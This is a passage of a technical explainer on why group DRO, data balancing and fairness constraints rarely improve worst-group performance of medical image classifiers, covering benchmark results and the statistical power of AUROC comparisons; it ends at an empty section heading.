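# Why group-robust and fairness training often fails to improve worst-group performance in medical imaging

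## What do worst-group and fairness training methods try to do?

Medical image classifiers are neural networks that estimate the probability that a scan or photograph shows a disease. Their accuracy often differs between groups of patients, such as men and women, age bands, ethnic groups, or patients at hospitals with different scanners. Researchers have developed many training methods to reduce these differences. Some aim to improve the model for the group on which it does worst, and others aim to make error rates equal between groups. In medical imaging, neither kind has reliably outperformed simply balancing the training data. Explaining why requires knowing what each method minimises.

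Suppose a classifier that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays is trained on 10,000 images, 9,000 from patients under 80 and 1,000 from patients 80 or over. This split is realistic. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) reports that the oldest age band makes up 13.49% of MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 376,206 images from Boston.

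The two age bands are the *groups* here. Some papers define groups by both the attribute and the label, which would give four: older patients with pneumothorax, older patients without it, and the same two for younger patients.

### Three objectives side by side

For each image the classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training compares that score with the label through a loss, usually cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A score of 0.9 on a true pneumothorax costs 0.11, and a score of 0.3 costs 1.20. The average over the $n_g$ images of group $g$ is the group's loss:

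$$L_g(h) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

If $\ell$ instead counts wrong answers, the same formula gives the *group error*, and the largest group error is the *worst-group error*. Training uses the loss because an error rate changes in jumps and so gives no useful gradient for gradient descent.

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), minimises the average loss over all images. This weights each group's loss by the group's share of the data, here 0.9 for younger patients and 0.1 for older patients. If both groups start with the same loss, halving it for older patients lowers the average only as much as cutting it by one eighteenth for younger patients.

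*Balancing* gives every group the same total weight. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compare two ways of doing this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. The first is to discard images until every group is as small as the smallest, which would leave 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients. The second is to keep every image but draw each older patient's image nine times as often as each younger patient's. A third option is to multiply the losses by weights, here 5 for older patients and 0.56 for younger ones.

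Worst-group training minimises the largest group loss and ignores the others. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) calls a model *minimax fair* if no other model in the class has a lower worst-group error. Nobody knows the lowest achievable worst-group error for a real imaging task, so in practice researchers compare two models and call the one with the lower worst-group error fairer.

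The table applies the three objectives to three imaginary models. Model A has a loss of 0.20 on younger patients and 0.60 on older patients, model B has 0.30 and 0.45, and model C has 0.40 and 0.42.

| Method | Quantity to minimise | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | $0.9\,L_{young} + 0.1\,L_{old}$ | **0.24** | 0.315 | 0.402 |
| Balancing | $0.5\,L_{young} + 0.5\,L_{old}$ | 0.40 | **0.375** | 0.41 |
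| Worst-group training | $\max(L_{young}, L_{old})$ | 0.60 | 0.45 | **0.42** |

A different model minimizes each objective. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) constructs a two-group problem with the same property. Each of the three models here is *Pareto optimal* among the three, meaning that switching to either of the others would make at least one group worse off. The numbers are for a case with a trade-off between the groups, though. When one setting of the network's parameters is best for both groups, it minimizes all three objectives.

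### One step of group DRO

The best-known method for worst-group training is *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) adapted to large networks. The name refers to preparing for the worst mixture of groups that a test set could contain. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when the mixture contains only the worst group.

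Group DRO keeps a weight for each group and shifts it gradually, because putting all the weight on the currently worst group would make training jump back and forth. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the full update, which is short enough to calculate by hand. The example here starts from model A, with a weight of 0.5 for each group and a step size of 0.1 for the weights.

1. Draw a group at random, each with the same probability, and then an image from that group. Say the draw gives an older patient, and the loss on the image is 0.60.
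2. Multiply the older group's weight by exp(0.1 × 0.60) = 1.062. It rises to 0.531, while the younger group's weight stays at 0.5.
3. Divide both weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1. The older group now has 0.515 and the younger group 0.485.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on this image, multiplied by 0.515. If some parameter stands at 1, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the parameter moves by 0.01 × 0.515 × 2 = 0.0103, to 0.9897.

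If the next draw is a younger patient with a loss of 0.20, that group's weight grows by a factor of only 1.020, leaving the older group at 0.51 and the younger group at 0.49. Fifty such pairs of draws, with the losses unchanged, would raise the older group's weight to 0.88. In real training, the weights move more slowly as the loss on older patients falls, and they reverse direction if the younger group's loss becomes the higher one. With a step size of 1 instead of 0.1, a single pair of draws would raise the older group's weight to 0.60. Zhang and colleagues tried step sizes of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

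Step 1 already balances the groups, because it samples them equally often. If the weights stayed fixed at 0.5, group DRO would be the same as balancing with a smaller learning rate, so any other effect must come from changes in the weights.

Diana and colleagues describe a closely related method as a game. In each round, a "regulator" raises the weights of groups with high error by the same exponential rule, and a "learner" responds with the best model for the current weights. After many rounds, a random choice among all the models so far comes close to minimax fairness. The proof holds only if the learner finds the best model every time. Sagawa and colleagues likewise prove convergence only for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one. Deep networks satisfy neither condition.

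Balancing and group DRO change only how much each training example counts, which makes both of them *reweighting methods*.

### From scores to decisions

The software calls an image positive when the image's score is above a cut-off called the *threshold*. *Sensitivity*, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of images with pneumothorax that score above the threshold. The *false positive rate* is the share of images without pneumothorax that score above it, and *specificity* is one minus that rate. Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate, so either one is hard to interpret without the other.

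Most studies apply one shared threshold to all groups, but they choose that threshold in different ways. Zhang and colleagues set nominal values for demonstration. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) uses the threshold at which sensitivity and specificity are about equal on validation data.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A group's AUROC compares that group's positives only with its own negatives. If every older patient's score rose by 0.1, their AUROC would stay the same, but their sensitivity and false positive rate at a shared threshold could both go up. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical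 Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, warn against comparing models by group AUROC alone because it leaves out how one group's positives rank against another group's negatives.

A model is *calibrated* if its scores are accurate as probabilities, so about 20% of images with a score of 0.2 should show pneumothorax. In a model calibrated within groups, this holds separately for older and younger patients.

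### Equality constraints

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced *equalised odds*, the most common fairness criterion in this literature. A classifier satisfies it if its prediction is independent of the group given the true label. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this means that all groups have the same true positive rate (sensitivity) and the same false positive rate. If the true positive rate is 0.80 for younger patients and 0.70 for older patients, and the false positive rates are 0.10 and 0.15, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and studies often report the larger. *Equal opportunity* is a weaker version that requires only equal true positive rates.

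Hardt and colleagues proposed to adjust the decisions after training, with different thresholds for different groups. An *equality constraint* builds the criterion into training itself, often as a penalty:

$$\text{average loss} + \lambda R$$

Here $R$ measures the violation and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the simplest form that Pfohl and colleagues test, $R$ compares mean scores. Suppose images with pneumothorax score 0.70 on average in younger patients and 0.50 in older ones. If the disease is equally common in both groups, the overall mean is 0.68, the groups deviate from it by 0.02 and 0.18, and the squared deviations sum to 0.0328. For images without pneumothorax, let the means be 0.10 and 0.20. The overall mean is then 0.11 and the squared deviations sum to 0.0082, so $R$ is 0.041. At $\lambda = 10$, the largest value in that study, the penalty is 0.41, which is more than model A's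 average loss of 0.24.

Training can reduce the penalty $R$ by raising the scores of older patients with pneumothorax, which requires recognising the disease better. It can also reduce $R$ without any better recognition, by lowering the scores of younger patients with pneumothorax. $R$ is even zero for a model that gives every image the same score, and Hardt and colleagues point out that constant predictions trivially satisfy equalised odds.

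Two score distributions can have the same mean but different shapes, so equal means do not guarantee equal error rates at a threshold. A stricter penalty compares the whole distributions. If they match within each label, equalised odds holds at every threshold, but the model may no longer be calibrated within each group. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that when a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect classifier cannot have both calibration within groups and equal mean scores within each label. Prevalence usually does differ between groups. In MIMIC-CXR, 4.04% of the images of White patients carry the pneumothorax label, against 1.81% for Black patients.

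Other methods aim to make the patient's group impossible to predict from the network's internal features, the numbers it computes from an image before the final score. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the group from the features, while the first is trained to predict the disease and make the group hard to predict. Disentangling methods split the features into a part for the disease and a part for the group, and force the two to be unrelated. If the features are fully independent of the group, the predictions satisfy *demographic parity*, meaning that each group gets an equal share of positive predictions, even if the disease is more common in one group. If the features are independent of the group among patients with the same label, the predictions satisfy equalised odds instead.

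### Three different goals

Papers on these methods use "fairness" to mean at least three things. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, distinguish these meanings and complain that researchers often judge a method designed for one kind of fairness by another.

One goal is to equalize error rates across groups for its own sake. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, consider this important when patients compete for something scarce, such as a bed in intensive care, because one group's gain is then another's loss. Diagnosis doesn't involve this competition, since a correct reading for a younger patient takes nothing away from an older one.

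For diagnosis, a more natural goal is the best possible performance for each group, on patients like those in the training data. Researchers usually check this with a *same-distribution test*, in which they set aside a random part of the data before training and measure each group's error on it. One model may not be best for every group, in which case researchers can use worst-group error to choose among models that trade off performance between groups.

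A model can easily meet one of these two goals without meeting the other. Model C is the best of the three for the worst group, but its losses are unequal, at 0.40 for younger patients and 0.42 for older patients. If no available model does better than 0.42 on older patients, equality requires raising the loss on younger patients to at least 0.42, which helps nobody. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Choosing the best model for each group doesn't tend to produce equality either. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that the best achievable performance usually differs between groups because their data differ.

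The third goal is good performance in a population less biased than the training data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) adopt this goal in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*. Chest drains show why it is separate from the other goals. Doctors insert these tubes to treat pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so they mostly appear in patients whose diagnosis is already known. A network can learn to find the tube instead of the collapsed lung. The tube is then a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used.

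Suppose 80% of the pneumothorax images show a drain, and a network that relies on drains detects 95% of those cases but only 45% of the rest. Its sensitivity on test data from the same distribution is 85%. A second network ignores drains and detects 70% of cases with or without one. The first network does better on the second goal (85% versus 70%) but worse among patients not yet treated (45% versus 70%). A training method that turned the first network into the second would therefore look like a failure on a random split of the data.

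Group DRO became known for its results on problems of this third kind. Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, so that 95% of the waterbirds in training appeared over water, and then tested on images where half of them did. They also defined groups by both bird and background. The error within each group does not depend on how common the group is, so even a random split can reveal that a model relies on the background, provided that someone has labelled it. Hospital data seldom include labels for drains. Zong and colleagues test models on images from a second hospital, which changes the population, but if doctors there also insert drains before the X-ray, the network that relies on drains will pass this test too.

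## What have experiments in medical imaging found?

Zhang and colleagues published the first benchmark of these methods on medical images in 2022. They trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and on CheXpert, another public chest X-ray collection, to recognise pneumothorax, fractures, and "No Finding", the label for an X-ray without abnormalities. They defined groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by four age bands, and compared ERM with nine alternatives.

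Two of the nine methods were simple baselines, balancing and training a separate model for each group. Three aimed to improve performance on the worst group. Of these, only group DRO needs group labels. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary model, then a second one with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. Adversarially reweighted learning uses a second network to weight the images so that the loss is as high as possible. The other four methods imposed equalised odds, using an adversary, a penalty on the scores or a formal constraint.

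Zhang and colleagues reserved a sixth of the images for testing and divided the rest into five parts. For each setting of each method, they trained five models, holding out a different part each time, and kept the setting with the highest average worst-group AUROC on the held-out parts. They then used bootstrapping to compare each method with balancing. They redrew the test images and the five models at random, with repeats, 250 times and recalculated the difference each time. The middle 95% of the results forms a confidence interval, and if it includes zero, the difference could be due to chance.

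No method significantly outperformed balancing on any measure. Group DRO did not significantly improve worst-group performance, and the two methods that don't use group labels seemed to produce worse models with less accurate probabilities. Balancing sometimes beat both ERM and separate models, especially on AUROC.

The selection rule partly explains the tie for the equality constraints. All four methods also sampled the groups equally, so a method with its penalty set to zero is the same as balancing. Selecting by worst-group AUROC favoured small penalties, and therefore models close to balancing. Large penalties equalised the error rates but worsened performance for every group. Zhang and colleagues left theoretical justifications of their findings to future work.

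### Beyond chest X-rays

Later in 2022, Zong and colleagues released a much broader benchmark. Its ten datasets include CT and MRI scans, retinal images and skin photographs, and range in size from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. The researchers trained more than 7,000 models using eleven algorithms, including ERM, balancing, group DRO and five methods that try to remove group information from the network's features.

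To test whether the algorithms differed, they ranked them from best to worst on each combination of dataset and attribute, such as skin images grouped by age, and then averaged each algorithm's ranks. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. If they do, a Nemenyi test identifies which pairs of algorithms differ. An algorithm has to do well on many datasets to get a good average rank, so one very large win has little effect.

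No algorithm, including balancing, was significantly better than ERM on worst-group AUROC, the AUROC gap between groups or overall AUROC. The advantage that balancing sometimes had on chest X-rays therefore did not hold in general. SWAD, which averages the network's parameters over many training steps and ignores groups, ranked first for both worst-group and overall AUROC, but its lead over ERM was not significant. The choice of which trained model to keep did significantly affect ERM's worst-group AUROC.

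Zong and colleagues also trained models on one of the two chest X-ray collections and tested them on the other, in both directions, and did the same with brain scans from MRI machines with different field strengths. Again, no method significantly outperformed ERM, and some that had ranked above it on the original data ranked below it on the new data.

### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

The 2022 benchmarks used networks with roughly 10 million parameters. Many researchers now start from a *foundation model*, a larger network that has already learned general features from a huge collection of images, and adapt it to a diagnosis. More varied training data could plausibly have removed the group differences or made them easier to correct.

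*FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 foundation models on 17 medical datasets, for classification and *segmentation* (outlining an organ or lesion). Group differences were common and were similar across models on the same dataset, which suggests that they come more from the data than from the models. Six mitigation methods, applied while fine-tuning a small share of the parameters, had limited effect.

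Adapting a foundation model more effectively doesn't reliably close the gaps between groups either. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, compared three ways of adapting Rad-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays. The best one, which combines features from several layers of the network, raised AUROC on all eight labels compared with a simple linear classifier, for example from 0.791 to 0.855 for pneumonia. But the differences between groups shrank for some labels and grew for others.

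The most thorough recent benchmark is Tan, Hu and Zhang's *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026). They suspected that earlier papers had compared new methods with poorly tuned versions of ERM, so they tuned every method separately on every dataset, which took more than 10,000 A100 GPU-hours. The two medical datasets among their seven, HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k, contain skin images labeled for malignancy. The other five include Waterbirds, the bird photographs on which Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO.

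The table gives worst-group results for some of the methods, averaged over five runs. The figures are AUROC times 100 for the skin datasets and percentage accuracy for Waterbirds.

| Method | HAM10000, by age | Fitzpatrick17k, by skin type | Waterbirds, by background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 | 88.4 | 84.2 |
| Balancing (resampling) | 84.8 | 89.0 | 84.9 |
| Group DRO | 84.0 | 90.1 | 84.5 |
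| Penalty on group gaps (GapReg) | 82.6 | 88.5 | 85.7 |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data (DFR) | 82.5 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Random image changes (RandAugment) | 84.7 | 90.2 | 84.5 |

Group DRO gained 1.7 points over ERM on Fitzpatrick17k but lost 0.7 on HAM10000, so a study that tested only Fitzpatrick17k could have reported an improvement. Of the seven datasets, Fitzpatrick17k was the only one where group DRO improved results for both groups, and on five it made both groups worse. The penalty on group gaps also made both groups worse on five datasets. Balancing changed the worst group's result by less than a point in all three columns.

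RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images (for instance, by rotating them or changing their contrast), was the only method that did at least as well as ERM for both groups on every dataset. It doesn't use group labels. Like SWAD's high rank, this suggests that general improvements in training can help the worst group as much as methods designed to help it.

Last-layer retraining improved both groups on all seven datasets when measured on validation data, but on only two when measured on test data. It worked very well on Waterbirds, with a gain of almost five points. Tan and colleagues found that many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, and they warn that results on such datasets may overstate how well these methods handle differences between real demographic groups.

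Smaller studies from 2026 also find that balancing often has little effect. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares six strategies, including balanced sampling and leaving the data unchanged, on a third chest X-ray collection. The spread of AUROC between groups did not differ significantly across the six (p = 0.32), and balanced sampling gave about the same worst-group AUROC as the original data. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) balanced the pretraining data by race and still found the same pattern of racial differences in the resulting models.

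### Methods that report gains

Some recent papers report that a group-aware method beat its baselines, though the gains from reweighting methods tend to be modest. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification via KL-Regularised Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2026) adds a penalty to group DRO that keeps the group weights from becoming too unequal. On chest CT scans, with a penalty strength of 0.5, it reached a mean F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and the share of positive predictions that are correct) of 0.835, against 0.804 for ordinary training with weighted classes. A strength of 0.1 improved on having no penalty, but at 0.3 the score was only 0.726. The difference between the scores at 0.3 and 0.5 is more than three times the reported gain, and this pattern is hard to explain except by unstable training or noise.

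Segmentation gives clearer evidence that reweighting can help in a medical task without an artificial bias. *Dice* measures the overlap between the outline that a model draws and the reference outline, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) reports that one mitigation method raised the median Dice score for Black subjects by 0.045 on heart MRI scans. Group DRO also raised their scores, but they remained significantly below those of White subjects. Most of the methods in the study did not bring a significant improvement.

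#### OxEnsemble

The largest recent gains in classification come from *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2026), which presents a method for datasets with very few examples from some groups. The method trains 21 small classifiers on top of one shared network, each on a different part of the data, and takes a majority vote. Each classifier also learns to predict the patient's group. The method then adjusts each classifier, using data it was not trained on, until every group reaches a required sensitivity.

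The paper's main measure, FairAUC, differs from AUROC. For each required sensitivity between 50% and 100%, the researchers find the highest accuracy a method can achieve while every group meets the requirement, then average these accuracies. For example, if a method could reach 80% accuracy when the required sensitivity is 60%, but only 50% accuracy when it is 90%, the average over those two requirements would be 65%.

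On Fitzpatrick17k, OxEnsemble scored 67.7%, compared with 51.3% for ERM and 57.0% for an ordinary ensemble. On HAM10000, it scored 71.1%, compared with 65.7% for ERM and just under 70% for the better of two other ensembles. OxonFair, another baseline, which adjusts a single model in a similar way, scored 67.9% on HAM10000. The researchers repeated each experiment on three random data splits and calculated 95% bootstrap intervals. They describe the lead over ERM on HAM10000 as significant, though some groups contain as few as 60 positive images.

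These results challenge the idea that nothing beats balancing, because the ERM baseline already sampled the minority groups more often. But OxEnsemble differs from reweighting in two ways. Voting makes predictions more reliable for everyone, and on HAM10000 this alone accounts for most of the gain. The adjustment also combines the disease score with the predicted group, which works much like giving each group its own threshold, whereas the ERM baseline had to use one threshold for all patients. Better decisions at the threshold and better recognition of disease both raise FairAUC, so the gains don't show that the network became better at ranking images in the worst group. Rystrøm and colleagues also didn't include group DRO in the comparison.

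Thresholds alone can have a large effect. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) examines rare findings in chest X-rays, where group DRO with an ordinary threshold missed 88.8% of the positives in MIMIC-CXR. Thresholds chosen for rare findings reduced this to 80.6% without retraining. The same rule also lowered the share of missed cases in the worst group for several other models, but it produced more positive calls for doctors to check.

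#### DuetMoE

*DuetMoE* (Tian, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more information instead of reweighting the examples. The network contains several sub-networks, called experts, and the patient's group determines which component selects among them. The full version also uses the patient's clinical record, including age and laboratory results. A second version, DuetMoE+, uses only images and group labels, and its training gives more weight to the patients in each group on whom it performs badly.

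The researchers tested the full version of DuetMoE on prostate MRI scans from three institutions, with 301 test patients. The score averages AUROC and a measure of how precisely the model finds lesions. DuetMoE scored 0.623 overall (95% interval 0.543 to 0.705), compared with 0.585 (0.505 to 0.674) for a plain network. At the institution with the lowest scores, DuetMoE scored 0.457, compared with 0.445 for the plain network and 0.484 for an earlier method, MoME. The intervals there are about 0.3 wide, so this experiment is weak evidence about which method is best for the worst group.

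The evidence is stronger for outlining the area to treat with radiotherapy on CT scans. At the lowest-scoring of three hospitals, the Dice score rose from 0.593 (0.557 to 0.624) with the plain network to 0.723 (0.687 to 0.755) with DuetMoE. An earlier model that also selects experts by group, dMoE, reached 0.693, so most of this gain didn't require the new method. The intervals for dMoE and DuetMoE overlap.

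Another radiotherapy experiment grouped 275 test patients by tumour stage and included group DRO:

| Method | Dice, all patients | Lowest Dice in any stage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.610 | 0.492 |
| Group DRO | 0.607 | 0.481 |
| dMoE | 0.650 | 0.586 |
| DuetMoE+ | 0.665 | 0.621 |

Group DRO did no better than the plain network, but selecting experts by tumour stage raised the lowest score by almost a tenth. The plain network did worst on the earliest stage, which had only 11 test patients. Even so, its interval for that stage (0.401 to 0.579) was well below that of DuetMoE+ (0.687 to 0.812).

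One possible reason is that tumour stage helps to determine how large an area doctors want to treat. If so, the label gives the network information that it could not fully work out from the scan, and reweighting the same scans could not supply that information. However, both versions need the group label for every new patient, and Tian and colleagues have not yet tested them with wrong or missing labels. On retinal images grouped by race, where the label may be less informative about the correct outline, DuetMoE+ scored almost the same as group DRO in the worst group, at 0.852 against 0.850.

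### The findings to explain

Some of the clearest gains come from experiments where researchers create the bias themselves. In four datasets, Alloula and colleagues trained models with ERM after artificially linking an attribute to the diagnosis. The models' AUROC fell by 0.10 to 0.25 on test data without that link. Group DRO and balancing could recover some of this loss, but only when given suitable groups.

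Any explanation of the medical imaging results therefore has to account for four findings:

- Worst-group methods such as group DRO usually do about as well as balancing.
- Strong equality constraints often lower performance, sometimes for every group.
- Balancing helps in some datasets and changes almost nothing in others.
- Reweighting can bring clear gains when researchers have built a known bias into the training data and test without it.

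## Could the tests be too noisy to show a gain?

The benchmarks mostly report that no method *significantly* outperformed balancing or ERM, but a test on too few patients can miss a real gain. A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a gain of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

### How precise is one AUROC?

Suppose a group has 100 test images with pneumothorax and 900 without, and the model's true AUROC for this group is 0.85. Another sample of 1,000 images would give a slightly different value, and the *standard error* is the typical size of this variation. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for it:

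$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}}$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative images. $Q_1$ is the probability that two random positive images both score above one random negative image, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive image scores above two random negative ones. The formula includes these terms because each image takes part in many comparisons, so a single positive image with a very low score falls below hundreds of negatives.

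A common approximation sets $Q_1 = A/(2-A) = 0.739$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A) = 0.781$. This gives a standard error of 0.025 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.90.

The standard error depends mostly on the number of positive images. Ten times as many positives would reduce it to 0.009, while ten times as many negatives would barely change it. A group can therefore have thousands of test images and still give an imprecise result if the disease is rare.

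Suppose a new method raises the true AUROC by 0.01. If researchers tested the old and new models on separate sets of 1,000 images, the measured difference would have a standard error of 0.035. They would find a significant difference about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if the models were equally good.

### Comparing two models on the same patients

Benchmarks test every method on the same images, which makes comparisons more precise. If the sample contains many difficult cases, both models do worse and the difference between them changes less. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to account for this. If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of $r$ and the same standard error $SE$, the standard error of their difference is $SE\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. In the example, this is 0.016 for $r = 0.8$ and 0.011 for $r = 0.9$. The power to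 detect a gain of 0.01 is still only about 10% at the lower correlation and 15% at the higher one.

The table shows roughly how many positive images the group would need for 80% power, with nine negatives for each positive.

| True gain in AUROC | Separate test sets (each) | Same images, $r = 0.8$ | Same images, $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,500 | 1,900 | 950 |
| 0.02 | 2,400 | 480 | 240 |
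| 0.05 | 380 | 76 | 38 |

In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated similar requirements for a starting AUROC of 0.80 and equal numbers of positive and negative patients. Detecting a gain of 0.02 required 909 to 3,709 patients of each kind, while a gain of 0.10 required 36 to 142. The lower end of each range applies to continuous scores, such as those of a neural network, when the two tests' results are strongly correlated.

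### Repeated images of one patient

These calculations treat every image as independent, but MIMIC-CXR averages almost six images per patient. If a pacemaker triggers a false alarm on one X-ray, it will probably do so on the patient's next X-ray too. In the extreme case where each patient had four images that always gave the same result, 1,000 images would provide only as much information as 250 independent ones, and the true standard error would be twice the calculated one.

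The solution is to resample patients, keeping each patient's images together. Lotfinia and colleagues tested how much this matters by shuffling the recorded race among patients, so that the groups differed only by chance. Tests that treated each image as a separate case still found a significant difference in 13% of comparisons for AUROC, 21% for sensitivity and 52% for the false positive rate. Resampling patients brought all three close to the intended 5%.

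Zhang and colleagues resampled images, so their intervals are probably too narrow. Intervals that are too narrow make chance differences look significant, so they can't explain why the study found no significant improvement. But correct intervals could include gains that the reported ones exclude.

### Gaps between equally good groups

Noise can make a measured gain too high or too low, but it inflates the gap between the best and worst groups on average, because that gap can't be negative. If four groups all have a true AUROC of 0.85 and a standard error of 0.025, the measured gap averages about 0.05. The lowest result averages about 0.825, so the worst group also looks worse than it is.

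Noise can also change which group scores worst. If a model performs equally well on all four groups, two independent tests will identify the same worst group only a quarter of the time. Even if its true performance is 0.02 worse on one of two groups, that group will still score higher in more than a quarter of tests. Training adds variation too, because the same method produces a different model with each random seed.

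Methods are harder to compare when their worst groups differ. If the worst group is Black patients for one model and Asian patients for another, the comparison loses some of the precision that comes from testing both models on the same patients. Researchers can avoid this by using validation data to choose one group, then comparing both models on that group.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that noise inflates all six summaries of group differences that they examined. For the variance between groups, the inflation has a simple form:

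$$\text{expected measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average squared standard error}$$

Subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured variance between groups corrects for sampling noise. Suppose four groups have AUROCs of 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88, each with a standard error of 0.0246. The measured variance is 0.00067 and the average squared standard error is 0.00061, which leaves 0.00006. The correction reduces the standard deviation between groups from 0.026 to 0.008.

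A confidence interval for the variance requires another correction. The data already contain chance differences between groups, and each bootstrap sample adds new ones, so Lum and colleagues subtract about twice as much. They tested this on 100 simulated groups of 50 people, with the same true performance in every group. In 1,000 repetitions, the 95% interval never contained the true variance of zero with no correction or a single correction, but contained it 99.7% of the time with the double correction. On real census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in the true positive rate by race and age, while the double-corrected intervals included zero.

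*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) provides software for testing group differences in medical imaging. Its test shuffles the group labels many times and checks how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. It first divides each difference by its standard error, which makes the test more reliable when groups vary in size. The software also requires stronger evidence when researchers test many groups, since some will differ by chance.

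Sutariya and Petersen found a significant difference between race groups in specificity for "No Finding" in an example from MIMIC-CXR, but not in AUROC. However, they sampled only about 35 positive images per label in each of five race groups. At an AUROC of 0.85, the standard error for each group would be about 0.04. Even if the model performed equally well on all five groups, the gap between the highest and lowest measured AUROC would average almost 0.10. The test could easily have missed a substantial difference in AUROC.

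### How many published gaps exceed chance?

Lotfinia and colleagues applied a similar check to published results. They examined 22 imaging studies, nine of which reported enough numbers for the check. For each reported gap, they simulated 2,000 sets of results for groups of the same sizes, assuming that true performance was identical across groups. They then counted how often the simulated gap was at least as large as the reported one.

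Only one of the 34 gaps in AUROC was significant. It was a gap of 0.014 between the sexes in Zong and colleagues' ERM model for MIMIC-CXR, where chance would produce a gap of about 0.003. When Lotfinia and colleagues assumed the largest variance mathematically possible, none of the 34 was significant. By contrast, 36 of the 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate were significant. Of the 21 such gaps in chest X-ray studies, 16 remained significant after an adjustment for repeated images.

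Some attempts to close an AUROC gap may therefore have failed because the real gap was small. But a non-significant gap can still be real and large. One model that Daneshjou and colleagues tested on skin images had an AUROC gap of 0.15 between skin tones, which was not significant because the smaller group had only 48 malignant images. In simulations with a true gap of 0.10, the stricter version of the test typically detected it only 37% of the time, and the standard version 71%. Of the 34 AUROC gaps, 20 come from a single CT study that tested ten versions of a model on the same patients, so they are far from independent.

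### Choosing which model to keep

Training produces many candidate models, and researchers choose among them using validation data. Zong and colleagues compared three selection rules for ERM on 18 combinations of dataset and attribute. The table gives the average rank of each rule, where 1 is best.

| Selection rule | Rank for worst-group AUROC | Rank for overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall performance | 2.53 | 1.56 |
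| Closest to an ideal model with every group's best AUROC | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| Best worst-group AUROC among Pareto-optimal models | 1.49 | 2.29 |

Selecting for the worst group was significantly better for that group than selecting for overall performance, without a significant loss in overall AUROC. Worst-group AUROC rose in 14 of the 18 combinations, but the median change was only about 0.005. The larger changes were on small datasets and ranged from a gain of 0.080 on lung CT scans grouped by age to a loss of 0.068 on retinal scans grouped by age.

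If a paper selects models by worst-group performance for its new method but by overall performance for ERM, it could report a gain that comes only from the different selection rules. Zong and colleagues avoided this by using worst-group performance to select models for every method.

Small validation sets also make the choice of training settings unreliable. PAPILA, a collection of 420 retinal images, has so few positives among younger patients that a typical split leaves one or two in the validation set and about three in the test set. Larger datasets have a milder version of this problem. If 20 settings are equally good and their validation AUROCs have a standard error of 0.025 and a correlation of 0.8, the one that scores highest will look about 0.02 better than it is. Researchers may then choose a setting that scored well by chance over one that is slightly better.

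### What do the null results rule out?

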